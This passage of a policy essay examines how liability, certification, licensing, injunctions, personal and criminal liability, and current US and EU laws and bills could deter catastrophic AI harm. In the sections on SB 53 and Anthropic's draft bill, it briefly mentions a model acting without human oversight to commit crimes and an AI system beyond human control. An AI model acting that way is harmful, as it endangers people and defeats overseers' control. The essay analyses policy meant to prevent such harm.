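The disagreement is about whether anyone can make a developer pay for a disaster it could not afford. Weil relies on punitive damages after near misses, but American law now allows these damages only within narrow limits. Without them, a developer has little financial reason to search for ways to prevent the largest disasters, and a regulator does not know what to require. A regulator could instead give the developer a reason to search by blocking a release until the developer showed that it was safe.

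Weil also concedes that some problems may require regulation or other government action. Liability does not fund safety research that helps every company, so governments may need to. Courts also could not trace some indirect harms. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of published models may be necessary. Weil adds that liability would have little effect on AI developers that a government had taken over, because officials respond more to politics than to damages. Without safety rules and state help, developers may also be unable to keep foreign governments from stealing their models.

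Ramakrishnan's position has moved towards regulation. In a September 2024 newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 Ramakrishnan wrote that such capabilities were now emerging and that regulation before the fact was urgently needed.

### Private certificates

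Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks tort law has serious shortcomings as the main way to govern the transition to advanced AI, though Ball does not dismiss it. One shortcoming is that tort law may move too slowly. Ball expects the cost of an AI capability to fall to roughly a tenth within about a year of its first appearance, so many more people can use or misuse it. A tort case can take years or even decades to reach judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and most cases settle without producing a ruling that other companies could follow.

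Ball doubts that a central regulator would adapt fast enough either. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort suits over what their customers did with a model, but not over harm a model caused on its own.

The certifiers could update their standards faster than courts or legislatures, and could compete to find better methods. They might also compete by being lenient, which Ball hopes government oversight would prevent.

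For the largest risks, though, relief from liability may be too small a reward to get developers to join a voluntary scheme, because liability itself is weak there. Protection from lawsuits is worth no more to a company than it expects to lose in them. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that a customer will use a model to do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer with $200 billion in assets expects to lose only $200 million, so it will not join if certification costs $300 million.

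### Licences and court orders

Under a licensing system, a company has to satisfy an authority before it trains or releases a model, and it earns nothing from the model until it does. Its incentive to take precautions therefore depends on the profit it would lose without a licence, not on how much harm it could pay for. For example, the shareholders of the $1.75 trillion company would not spend $5 billion a year on a precaution worth only $1.75 billion a year to them, but they would if they needed it to get a licence for a model that earned $10 billion a year.

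The difficulty with licensing is deciding what should count as proof of safety. An authority that demands too much proof will block useful models, but if it accepts a developer's own tests, it may approve a dangerous model. Licensing also works only where the government can detect unlicensed training.

A court can also stop an activity before it does harm by issuing an injunction. American courts normally require the person asking for one to show that they will probably suffer an injury that money could not repair. Human extinction is such an injury, but a claimant would struggle to show that it was likely. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider in Switzerland, fearing that it might destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not give them the right to sue.

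In a letter of 15 October 2026, Anthropic told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds that it poses a serious risk, according to *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (Rozen, 2026). Anthropic opposes a requirement to build "kill switches" for entire models, and would prefer to disable a particular AI agent or cut off a particular customer. That would do less damage to the model's other users, but it might not be enough if the model itself were dangerous.

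The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model without going to court first, if the secretary found in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company would get a quick hearing. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

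A company that defied the order would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation. Over 90 days, one violation would cost up to $900 million, about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A company might well pay that to stay ahead of its rivals, so the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations matter more than the fine.

### Making managers answer personally

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making a developer's directors and senior managers personally liable for a catastrophe if the company did not hire independent experts to look for that kind of risk. These directors and managers might also be liable if the company left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

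Managers could not pay for a catastrophe either, so this would do little for victims. Its advantage is that a manager can avoid the liability cheaply. For a manager with $50 million who sees a 1 percent chance of losing it all in such a case, avoiding that risk is worth $500,000, and the company would pay for the experts. The law would have to stop companies from insuring their managers or promising to cover the damages. Like any other payment after a disaster, this liability could not deter a manager who expected no court to survive.

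Criminal law can apply earlier, because a legislature can make dangerous conduct a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found signs of rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had become ill or that the president had intended to break the law.

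Prison is a stronger threat than liability, but it deters managers only if they know what the law forbids. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010. The company's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, later received a one-year prison sentence for conspiring to break mine safety standards. Prosecutors could bring that charge without proving that he caused the explosion, because the standards already existed. They could bring a similar charge over AI only if there were a clear safety rule to enforce.

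### What current laws and bills do

Most American legislation on frontier AI so far requires disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. Ramakrishnan notes that its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue, and the maximum fines are between $1 million and $3 million per violation. These laws may help officials notice a danger, but the fines alone would do little to deter a company worth over a trillion dollars.

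The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them.

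The bill would work best for disasters a developer could afford. A disaster that killed 100 people would cost $1.42 billion at $14.2 million per death, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's first-day value. For disasters that would bankrupt the developer, Ramakrishnan's example suggests that strict liability is the wrong choice, because the company would have to pay however careful it had been. The bill keeps negligence claims, but they would not restore the incentive to take care, because the company would still be strictly liable.

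Illinois's Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, takes the opposite approach. It would shield a developer from liability for disasters of about the same size if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield would have little effect on compensation after a $10 trillion disaster, when victims could collect only a small part of their losses anyway, but victims of a $10 billion disaster could lose everything they might have recovered. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a conditional shield gives a company less reason to do more than the conditions require.

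The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes software makers strictly liable for defective products and removes the limit that countries could previously place on a maker's total liability. A developer could still go bankrupt, and the directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove that a careless company caused harm, but the European Commission withdrew it after governments and legislators failed to agree. The AI Act comes closer to dealing with harm that a company could not pay for, because the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

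Anthropic's draft bill would let the US government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

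In November 2026 the White House's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory action over cyber incidents for at least a year, so that AI companies would report them more readily, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The advice covers penalties from agencies, not lawsuits by victims.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it does about harm nobody could pay for |
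|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires risk plans and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Requires safety plans and incident reports |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Allows compensation schemes but does not require them |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Nothing |
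| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Lets the Commission withdraw a model |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Published July 2026 | Lets victims collect from several developers, up to what they own |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced in 2026 | Requires safety reports in exchange for a shield |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model |
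| Anthropic's draft bill | Presented to lawmakers by October 2026 | Lets the government block a release |
| House draft on suing developers | Circulated October 2026 | Makes suits easier, which adds nothing to what a company can pay |
| White House advice on cyber incidents | Given to agencies November 2026 | May bring earlier warnings |

The American government has already restricted AI models without any of these bills. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. A Senate proposal to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, stalled before the November elections.

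Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only when a catastrophe was imminent. This would protect companies from orders based on vague fears, but imminent danger may be the hardest thing to prove about a model that behaves well in every test. Both bills would also make the leading developers publish safety information and admit outside auditors or evaluators, whether or not a catastrophe was imminent. That should help officials recognise a danger before the first disaster, although the company they were trying to stop would still hold much of the evidence.
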